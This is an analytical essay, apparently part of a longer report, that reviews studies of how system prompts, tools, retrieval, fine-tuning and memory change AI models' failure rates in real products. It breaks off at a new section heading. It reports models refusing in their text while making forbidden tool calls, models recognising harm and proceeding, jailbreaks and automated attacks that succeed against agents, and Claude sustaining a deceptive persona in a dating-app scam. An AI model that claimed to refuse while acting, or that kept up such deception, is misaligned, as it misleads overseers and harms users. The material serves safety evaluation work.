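Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested forecasts across a bigger change in traffic. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with recent rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. This is one of the few measurements that could inform a choice of k. If a factor of 11 also held between visible and hidden traffic, the overall rate in the gibberish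 example would be below about 0.05%.

There is little reason to think it would hold for products with tools. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including those six, so the two figures presumably use different averages. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, so the study did not test predictions about operators' products.

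Replays can include tools if the tester knows enough about them. Williams and colleagues used an unreleased model to replay about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model simulated the tools' responses so that the unreleased model could not damage live systems. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

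OpenAI had all of this because the sessions took place inside the company. The screening firm has the equivalent for its assistant: the CV index, the email code and the logs. The firm could replay its own traffic with a new model before switching, but the developer would need the firm's help to do the same. Under zero data retention, the developer would not have the conversations to replay.

OpenAI now uses replays before releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes replays of staff coding sessions as a signal about risk inside the company "rather than as a direct measure of external deployment safety", because internal and external traffic differ. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

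A comparison between two models may carry over to operators' products better than a failure rate does. If a product's tools made both models fail ten times as often, Astra would still fail half as often as Sol. But the tools might affect one model more than the other, and comparisons do not always carry over even between sets of chats. In tests by Williams and colleagues, WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better in ChatGPT 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

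## An experiment on tools and system prompts

A comparison between two models is useful to operators only if it still holds after they add their own system prompts and tools. In February 2026, two independent researchers, Cartagena and Teixeira, tested how much the system prompt matters once a model has tools. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), they gave six models simulated workplace tools, asked mostly for things the models should refuse, and tried three endings to the system prompt. The experiment cost about $120 in API fees.

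### How the test worked

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each acted as an assistant in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In employment, for example, the model was an HR analytics assistant at an invented company, with access to employee records and pay data. Each field had four or five mock tools, which returned made-up records with planted personal details.

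The base prompt for each field told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The researchers then ran every request under three versions of it:

- The neutral prompt added nothing.
- The safety prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, to leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and to explain why if it could not comply.
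- The tool-encouraging prompt told the model to call the relevant tools before answering and to use as many as would help.

Each field had seven requests for restricted data. Most used manipulation, such as a false claim of authority or an invented emergency. Two more requests per field asked only for permitted data and served as controls. Every request came in two versions, one that named the tool and one that described only the goal. The researchers ran each version three times with no monitoring, three times with silent logging, and three times with software that blocked forbidden calls. This produced 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 with restricted requests and 3,887 with controls.

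The main measure was the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. In most fields, any call to a tool that opens sensitive data was forbidden, and in two fields the scoring program also checked which data the model requested. An attempt counted against the model even if the blocking software stopped it.

A second measure, which covers the text, counts a run as a refusal if the model's final message declines the request and contains none of the planted personal details. The "GAP" in the title refers to a run in which the model refuses in the text but also makes a forbidden call. For example, a model might tell a manager that it cannot share an employee's file after it has already requested the file.

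### How much the system prompt changed

The table gives the share of restricted requests on which each model attempted no forbidden call, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% (77–83) | 95% (93–97) | 74% (71–77) |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% (27–34) | 73% (69–76) | 16% (13–19) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% (30–37) | 57% (54–61) | 24% (21–27) |
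| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% (18–24) | 38% (34–41) | 50% (46–53) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% (27–34) | 64% (60–67) | 25% (22–28) |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% (20–26) | 60% (56–64) | 15% (13–18) |

The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 21 percentage points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. The safety wording helped all six models and raised GPT-5.2's score from 31% to 73%.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe Claude as the least sensitive to the prompt, which is true in percentage points. But Claude's failure rate rose from 5% under the safety prompt to 26% under the tool-encouraging one, a factor of about five, while GPT-5.2's rose from 27% to 84%, a factor of about three. The factor is what matters to a developer who wants to assume that hidden traffic fails at most k times as often as visible traffic. (GPT-5.2 had less room to move, since a rate of 27% cannot rise fivefold.)

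The effect of a given wording can also be hard to predict. Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools made it use them less, which the researchers could not explain. The share of runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and DeepSeek's safe rate also rose.

The intervals in the table are too narrow because the roughly 750 runs in each cell come from only 84 differently worded requests, each repeated nine times. If the nine repeats of a request always had the same result, the sample would be equivalent to 84 independent runs, and GPT-5.2's interval under the neutral prompt would be roughly 21% to 42% instead of 27% to 34%. When Cartagena and Teixeira kept only one run of each request, the improvement from the neutral prompt to the safety prompt was still statistically significant for every model.

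### Refusing in words while acting

Even with the safety prompt, the researchers found 219 runs in which a model refused in its text but also attempted a forbidden call. These were about 5% of the runs on restricted requests under that prompt. All six models did this, and nearly half of the cases were in the legal field.

The combination was much more common under the tool-encouraging prompt. GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 runs, and in 211 of them (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. Claude did so in 7% of the runs where it refused in its text. A developer who checked only the final messages would have counted all of these runs as refusals.

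Some of these violations may be less serious than they sound. The tool calls come before the final message, so a model could open a record, see what it contains and decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira count the attempt as the violation because a real system would already have released the data to the model. An operator might reasonably treat that as a smaller failure than showing the data to a user. But if the tool sends emails, the email has already gone out by the time the model refuses in its final message.

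The researchers also used a keyword search to classify the models' reasoning. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, the search classed its reasoning as recognising the risk and going ahead anyway. This count is rough because the search's error rate was not measured. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt at manipulation but reasoned that the tools' own access controls would decide what the user could have. It did not have the tools' code, so it could not know whether such controls existed.

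In this run, the controls did exist, and the software blocked forbidden calls. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs with personal data in the final message by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. An operator that blocks such calls may therefore have a much lower failure rate than the one measured by testing the model alone.

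### Safety by not using tools

Claude scored high under the neutral prompt mostly because it made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, the six models had similarly low safe rates, between 11% and 24%.

The safety prompt worked in much the same way. It raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs with no tool call from 22% to 67%, but it raised the safe rate among the remaining runs only from 11% to 15%. If that rate had stayed at 11%, the overall safe rate would still have reached about 71%, so nearly all of the improvement to 73% came from the model using tools less often.

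The researchers' conclusion that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance and not better judgement seems too strong, because the right response to most of these requests was to call no tool. Counting only the runs with a tool call leaves out most of the cases in which a model correctly declined. The 11% to 24% figures do show that once a model had started to act on a bad request, it seldom kept to permitted calls.

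Avoidance is good only if the model still does its legitimate work. The control requests do not show whether it did, because the researchers scored them for forbidden calls and not for whether the model finished the task. An assistant that never opened a CV would get the same score as Claude, which made no forbidden calls in 648 control runs.

Safety wording can also make refusals less honest. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested four models with tools and found that a system prompt framed around safety made all four more likely to invent a privacy or security reason for withholding a record. For example, a model might tell a recruiter that policy protects a candidate's file when no such policy applies.

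### What a test with one prompt misses

The employment field most resembles the screening assistant, although its records covered existing employees, not job applicants. The table shows how often each model attempted a forbidden call in that field. Most cells are based on about 126 runs, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
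|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50% | 29% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67% | 38% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43% | 21% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 49% | 22% | 70% |

Suppose a developer whose model behaves like GPT-5.2 tests it only with the neutral prompt and reports a failure rate of 52%. The screening firm's prompt forbids the model from revealing one applicant's details to another, so the firm's rate on the same requests might be closer to 17%. A competitor that tells its assistant to look up everything it can about each candidate might have a rate closer to 64%. The developer's figure would be wrong for both products, and neither firm could tell from it whether its own rate was higher or lower.

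Testing all three prompts would give the developer a range, but to calculate an average it would also need to know what share of requests comes with each kind of prompt. If half the requests had safety wording, 40% had neutral wording and 10% had tool-encouraging wording, the average would be about 36%. The developer could estimate these shares from the system prompts it is allowed to read, but it could not do this for products whose requests it never receives.

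The system prompt changes the ranking of models too. GPT-5.2 failed less often than DeepSeek with the neutral prompt (52% against 67%) but more often with the tool-encouraging prompt (64% against 43%). An operator that chose between them based on results with the developer's default prompt could have picked the worse one for its product.

The field of work made a similar difference. Under the neutral prompt, employment had the highest average safe rate of the six fields, at 56%, and education had the lowest, at 20%. GPT-5.2's safe rate was 48% in employment and 12% in education.

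### From the test to real use

None of these percentages estimates how often a real product fails, because most of the requests were deliberate attempts to get restricted data, while most recruiters ask for ordinary things. If 1 in 10,000 requests to the screening assistant resembled those in the test, a 52% failure rate on them would add 0.0052 percentage points to the assistant's overall failure rate, and a 17% rate would add 0.0017. Nobody knows the real share of such requests, and it could vary between operators by more than the failure rates do.

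The medical-leave email would not appear in the test, because the recruiter's request was legitimate and the mistake was in what the search retrieved.

The tools were also simpler than real ones: they had no logins or permission checks, and they returned all their data regardless of the model's query. The scoring program could usually identify a forbidden call from the tool's name alone. The name would not be enough for the screening assistant, which needs to open CVs all day, because whether it should open a particular CV depends on who is asking and why.

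A smaller problem is that the researchers detected refusals by searching for set patterns of words. The results matched GPT-5.2's judgments 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the search had missed a refusal, so the count of 219 is probably a little low. These errors don't affect the safe rates in the tables, which do not depend on the text.

The comparison between prompts is more reliable than any single rate, because only a few sentences in the prompt changed while the requests and tools stayed the same. It covers only English requests, each made in a single message. The experiment also had no version without tools, so it cannot show how the same models would have answered these requests in a chat app.

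### Browser agents and their chat versions

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in an earlier study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, which are models that operate a web browser for a user, each with a matching chat version. For instance, a chat request might ask for a fraudulent email, while the browser version asked the agent to write and send one. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites so that the agents could do no real damage.

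GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent, and nobody tried to trick it in either case. When people rewrote the requests it had refused, the agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks. The rise from 12% to 74% is the better measure of the browser set-up's effect, because the 98 also includes the effect of the rewriting. Cartagena and Teixeira nonetheless cite the 98 as evidence that an agent will do what its model refuses in chat.

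Other models changed less. Claude 3 Opus attempted 11% of the tasks as an agent, and Llama 3.1 attempted 10%. When Kumar and colleagues gave the chat models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, the models refused about as often as they did without tools. Adding a long web page to the request weakened only Gemini's refusals. So neither tools nor long text alone explains GPT-4o's result, and something about the complete agent must have contributed.

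Chiang et al. (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, identified three design features of web agents that make harmful requests more likely to succeed: putting the user's input in the system prompt, producing actions over several steps, and giving the model a running history of its observations and actions. An operator chooses all three. Chiang et al. also warn that tests on imitation websites can give misleading results.

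GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors carry out far fewer openly stated harmful requests. In the browser tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), GPT-5.2 carried out 1.2% of harmful goals that testers stated openly. When testers used adversarial methods, GPT-5.2 carried out 20.3% and GPT-5.4 carried out 29.2%. The tasks differ from those of Kumar and colleagues, so the fall from 74% to 1.2% only roughly measures the improvement.

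### Later experiments

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (October 2026) added the missing chat version to a test modelled on *Mind the GAP*. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the requests. When tools were available, 10% to 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The versions with tools also named the tools, so the change in wording may explain some of these unsafe calls.

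The system prompt mattered here as well. Safety wording reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls in all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Wording that encouraged tool use raised the share in only two of the five. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that safety wording cut harmful tool calls by an average of 14.2 percentage points in six small models, but the models still made a call on 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

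*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested situations closer to ordinary office work. Its 1,072 simulated scenarios put an agent under pressure to finish a task that it should stop or pass to a person. In one, an agent checking a building permit finds that a fire-safety inspection is still outstanding, but closes the case after the user repeatedly asks it to.

Across 12 models, an average of 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. This spread suggests that some models are much safer than others when they use tools, although an agent that did very little would also count as safe.

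Jia and colleagues ran each scenario with two prompts, one telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and the other warning it against actions outside normal operations. The warning lowered the unsafe rate for most models. It worked better against agents exceeding their authority than against failures caused by misleading information or long tasks. For the screening assistant, this suggests that a warning against unauthorised disclosure might stop a recruiter from persuading the model to disclose information, but help less when the software has already given the model the wrong applicant's history.

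The software around a model can also make it more vulnerable to attack while having little effect on how it handles direct requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 on its own with GPT-5.5 inside four systems for scientific work. When harmful requests were made directly, the model complied with 3.3% of them on its own and 4.0% to 10.7% inside the systems. When an automated attacker adapted its requests, the model complied with 1 of 50 on its own and 27 to 30 of 50 inside the systems. A developer that ran the attack only on the bare model would have missed almost all of these failures.

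Some products also let the model keep notes from one session to the next, and these can change its behaviour without anyone editing the system prompt. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that notes from harmless earlier sessions made GPT-5.6 more likely to take unsafe actions in later ones. If a recruiter once let the screening assistant send a rejection without review, a note about it might lead the assistant to skip the review next time. Two employers with the same product and prompt could then have different failure rates, depending on what their recruiters had done.

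## Experiments on retrieval and fine-tuning

Retrieved documents can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request, even when the documents are harmless. Fine-tuning can have the same effect, even when the training data is harmless. Both retrieval and fine-tuning can also make failures rarer, depending on the model and on what the operator adds.

### Harmless documents and harmful answers

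An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether a safe model and safe documents make a safe system. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for retrieval.) Working at Bloomberg, they put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched the question. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

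Wikipedia contains some dangerous material, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a harmful answer to the question. The table excludes those sets and shows the remaining unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | about 26 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 2.3 |
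| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | about 2 |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.65 |

Gemma's improvement is misleading because the model was bad at using documents in general, and refused to answer 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the text.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model turned harmless information into harmful advice, as when it used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to suggest ways of evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, although its instructions said to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training does not carry over to summarising sources because it mostly uses questions without documents. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the documents may not account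 for the whole rise.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer. Harmful responses were least common with random documents, even less common than with no documents, so a long input is not enough to weaken refusals.

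Their results for documents on the right topic partly conflict with Bloomberg's. When these documents did not contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as with no documents, or less often. Phi's rate was slightly higher, and only Qwen-2.5-7B's was clearly higher.

A third study, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), found a larger effect. It tested eight open-weight models with 320 harmful requests and real web pages about the same subjects. The models gave harmful answers 28.7% of the time on their own and 47.1% of the time when they first used a tool to fetch a relevant page. The researchers also scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), which let them compare different kinds of pages and ways of delivering them.

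| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| An irrelevant page, fetched with a tool | 1.72 |
| A page opposing the harmful act, fetched with a tool | 2.25 |
| A page enabling the harmful act, fetched with a tool | 2.91 |
| Relevant pages of all kinds, fetched in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The same pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The same pages, fetched before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |

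Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average score by 25%. Nawal and colleagues think that a page about a dangerous subject brings out related knowledge the model already has. In support of this, they found that the harmful details were often missing from the page and that masking the subject's key words restored the refusals. They also propose a "commitment bias", in which a model that has already fetched a page for a request is less likely to refuse the request afterwards. Fetching the page before the harmful request arrived lowered the score in seven of the eight models.

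These effects were much smaller in some closed models. Opposing pages raised the average by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models. Fetching the page in advance made DeepSeek-V3's answers more harmful instead of less.

All three studies found that the effect depends heavily on the model. In the two that tried irrelevant documents, these did not raise the average rate of harm. The studies' results differ on how much damage a relevant but harmless document does. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since Nawal and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser needed two of three automated judges to call a response unsafe. The studies also used different models, nearly all of which were small or are now old. None of the studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

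*Before Retrieval Begins*, the later study by Nawal and colleagues, gave seven models a tool for fetching pages and let them decide whether to use it. After a model had fetched a page for a harmful request, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. This result is not a fourth comparison and does not show what retrieval added. A model probably fetches pages mainly for the requests it was going to answer anyway, and the researchers had picked the page that did most to enable each harmful act.

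In the study, a developer who checked only the requests that used a tool would have missed most of Mistral-7B's harmful answers. The model fetched a page for 7.8% of harmful requests, and all of those answers were harmful. It answered most of the other requests from its own knowledge, and its overall rate of harmful answers was 67.2%.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that both models then gave more harmful responses. This is a problem for hosted fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads examples and the developer trains the model on them. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the developer does not repeat its expensive safety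 training afterwards, so it implicitly assumes that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often makes it comply with more harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using five harmless datasets. Three datasets contained general instructions or coding requests, one maths word problems and one medical questions. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

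The kind of data made a large difference. The table gives the range across datasets and repeated runs for four of the models, all trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to the model.

| Model | Before | After general or coding data | After maths or medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
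| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

Narrow data were not always safe, since the maths problems raised the rate for another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 percentage points. The small falls in the last column are weak evidence of improvement because each rate comes from only 288 requests. Qwen3-32B's fall from 2.1% to 0.3%, for example, is a change from six requests to one.

If the screening firm trains a model to give a one-word verdict on each CV, its data will look more like the maths and medical sets. If it trains the model to write emails in the house style, its data will look more like the general instructions. This is a reason to expect more trouble from the email project, but the firm would have to test both because of the OLMo result.

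It would also have to test again after each round of training. Cao and colleagues repeated each LoRA run three times, changing only the random seed, a number that affects things like the order of the examples. The three results differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Fraser and colleagues also found that results varied with the seed. Their small Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests.

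Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models comply with more harmful requests because they forget which requests are harmful. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which they fitted to each original model and applied unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions, so the information was still there. But at the last step before the answer, the activity for harmful requests had moved towards the pattern for harmless ones. The experiment does not establish that this shift caused the extra compliance.

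A hosting developer could use the same measurement to rank fine-tuned versions of one model by how much their refusals had weakened. The developer would need test requests and access to the model's internal activity, but none of the customer's traffic. The measurement doesn't give a failure rate, and its scores can't be compared between different models.

### What hosted services check

OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 models, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method for tasks such as classification, which would include sorting CVs. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. On its Azure service, Microsoft screens the training data and stops the fine-tuning job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, in categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses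 before the customer can deploy it.

Screening the data cannot catch the problem that Qi and colleagues found, because the data contains nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes this point and notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Testing the finished model is a better check because it can detect weaker refusals whatever caused them.

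Even a good test covers only the failures its designers chose to check for. Suppose the screening firm's recruiters have tended to turn down older applicants. A file of their past decisions contains no hate speech or violence, and a model trained on it may still refuse every dangerous request. The model could pass both of Azure's checks while rejecting older applicants.

The checks can also change without the customer knowing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file even though its own moderation model flagged nothing in it. These are only two complaints, but they suggest that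 passing depends partly on which version of the check is used.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a broader review, in which an AI agent examines the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then rates the risk from 0 to 10.

There is much less evidence about hosted models than about downloadable ones. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but reported the results separately because they knew too little about the training process, and had too little control over it, to make a direct comparison. Outside researchers now have fewer chances to run such experiments at OpenAI. Since July 2026, only organisations that had recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to start new fine-tuning jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

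### Changes that make failures rarer

An operator's product can be safer than the bare model. The screening assistant searches an index of CVs, so a question about explosives would probably retrieve nothing relevant. This resembles the tests with random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which gave the lowest rate of harmful responses in all five models, partly because the models more often replied that the documents did not contain the answer. This protection is weaker than refusing because the request is harmful, since it would disappear if someone added a relevant document to the index.

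Filters can have a larger effect. When Nawal and colleagues passed answers through Llama Guard 3, the rate of harmful answers with a fetched page was 5.1%, compared with 28.7% for the same models with neither a page nor a filter. A developer that tested only the bare models would have overestimated the filtered product's failure rate more than fivefold. However, the filter had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, which many operators would find too high. A filter that checked the request and the page together stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones.

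Retrieval can also make attacks less effective. An and colleagues used an automated method to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it normally refused. Most of these attacks stopped working once the model also received documents. Attacks designed with the documents included worked better, so retrieval helps mainly against attackers who do not know what the product retrieves.

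Fine-tuning can strengthen refusals if the examples teach models to refuse. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with answers. In three of the models, tool calls for harmful requests then fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four, one lost some of its ordinary tool use, two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

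A fall in the failure rate may also mean that fine-tuning has broken the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers were so incoherent that judgments of their safety became unreliable.

### Why a fixed multiplier fails

These experiments give no standard factor, for either retrieval or fine-tuning, by which a developer could multiply the failure rate from its own tests. In Bloomberg's study, retrieving harmless documents multiplied the rate of unsafe answers by between 0.65 and about 26. In the study by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on general or coding data multiplied Llama-3.1-8B's rate by about 49 to 84 and Ministral's by about 2 to 4.

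This is partly because Ministral started at 24.3% and had less room to rise. But adding a fixed number of percentage points works no better, because the same three datasets added as little as 11 points to Qwen3-32B's rate and as much as 67 to Ministral's.

Using the largest factor as a worst case doesn't help much either. Multiplying by 84 gives a ceiling above 100% for any model with a base rate above 1.2%. And 84 is the largest factor only for the LoRA runs. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate as high as 84.4%, about 120 times the original.

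The factors may also fail to combine, so a developer with an accurate factor for retrieval and another for fine-tuning could still be badly wrong about a product that used both. An and colleagues found that harmless documents multiplied the rates of the two Mistral models they tested by 1.7 and 2.3. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model with the safety training removed. Multiplying its rate of 38.5% by those factors gives 66% to 88%, but its actual rate with documents was 36.7%. Zephyr already answered so many harmful questions without documents that adding them made little difference. The comparison is rough because Zephyr may come from a different Mistral version.

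All of these factors concern harmful requests, not mistakes like the medical-leave email. *RAG-Safety-Bench* excludes privacy on the grounds that Wikipedia contains no private information.

### What a developer could publish

Failure rates measured for a range of typical products would be more useful than a multiplier. A developer could report how often its model fails alone, with relevant documents, with irrelevant documents, and with a tool that sends messages, using several system prompts in each case. If it sells fine-tuning, it could add results for models fine-tuned on narrow and general data, with enough repeated runs to show how much the rates vary.

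The most useful test for the screening firm would use a mock company with invented records, where the search sometimes returns the wrong person's file. It would count how often the model passes that file on. The firm could start from that figure and then test its own index and prompts. The developer could run the whole set of tests without reading any customer's data.

Developers can also run such tests more easily than outsiders. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and could have led to a ban. They asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

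Such figures would naturally go in the model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its abilities and limits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed model cards for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found that 99.6% of the models had a card and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. They complain that this content often consists of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail.

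The 75.2% figure probably makes the cards look better than they are, because the analysis searched for safety-related keywords, and a card can mention bias or security without reporting any measurements. The study covers only models with downloadable weights, so it excludes the longer documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their closed models.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card with three main parts: the models from which a model was derived, the source of its safety training, and the results of practical safety tests. The first part would help a firm that downloads a ready-made CV screener, because the effect of fine-tuning depends so much on the original model. The test results would help most if they covered products as well as bare models. A card could meet the proposal's aims with tests of the model alone, leaving the firm without a figure for a model that reads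 CVs and sends emails.

The firm also cannot assume that a popular model comes with better information. In the 500 cards, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety documentation a model had. The developer's identity was a much better guide. Meta's and Google's cards generally covered more safety topics than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

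## Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse

Model cards describe tests that developers run before release. Some developers also publish threat-intelligence reports on how people misused their models after release. These reports draw on real traffic, including some from other companies' products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the journalist Constantin (2026) called it Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse.

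The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. The misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, a distillation campaign, involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos models for the lack of cyberattacks using them, but it doesn't report how much traffic each model handled, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the safeguards.

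The report describes nine influence operations, six weapons cases, five biology cases and one network of deceptive dating apps. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so the counts don't show which kinds of misuse are more common.

### The dating apps

An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages from their fake members, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, with Claude handling about 2.36 million messages. Like the screening firm, the studio was an operator, and it got access to Claude through API resellers.

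Anthropic could examine the system prompt and the conversations, but they looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. The prompt included an instruction that the personas never admit they were automated. An honest companion app might use the same instruction, because its users know they are talking to an AI and want it to stay in character. Here the instruction was deceptive because of the studio's advertising, which did not appear in the prompt or the conversations.

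Anthropic learned other details from outside the conversations. The apps mixed AI personas with real people, at a ratio of about three to one, and the studio paid the real people to make video calls to convince users that the service was genuine. Other companies' models suggested replies for these workers and edited the profile pictures. Anthropic cites the studio's developer documentation but doesn't explain how it obtained the documents. Since the studio also wrote software with Claude, its coding sessions are a likely source. Anthropic would not have this kind of information about most operators' businesses.

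Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway. If every deceptive reply counts as a failure, the failure rate in this product was close to 100%. A reviewer who knew nothing about the advertising might have recorded a rate close to zero from the same transcripts.

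### The virologists' platform

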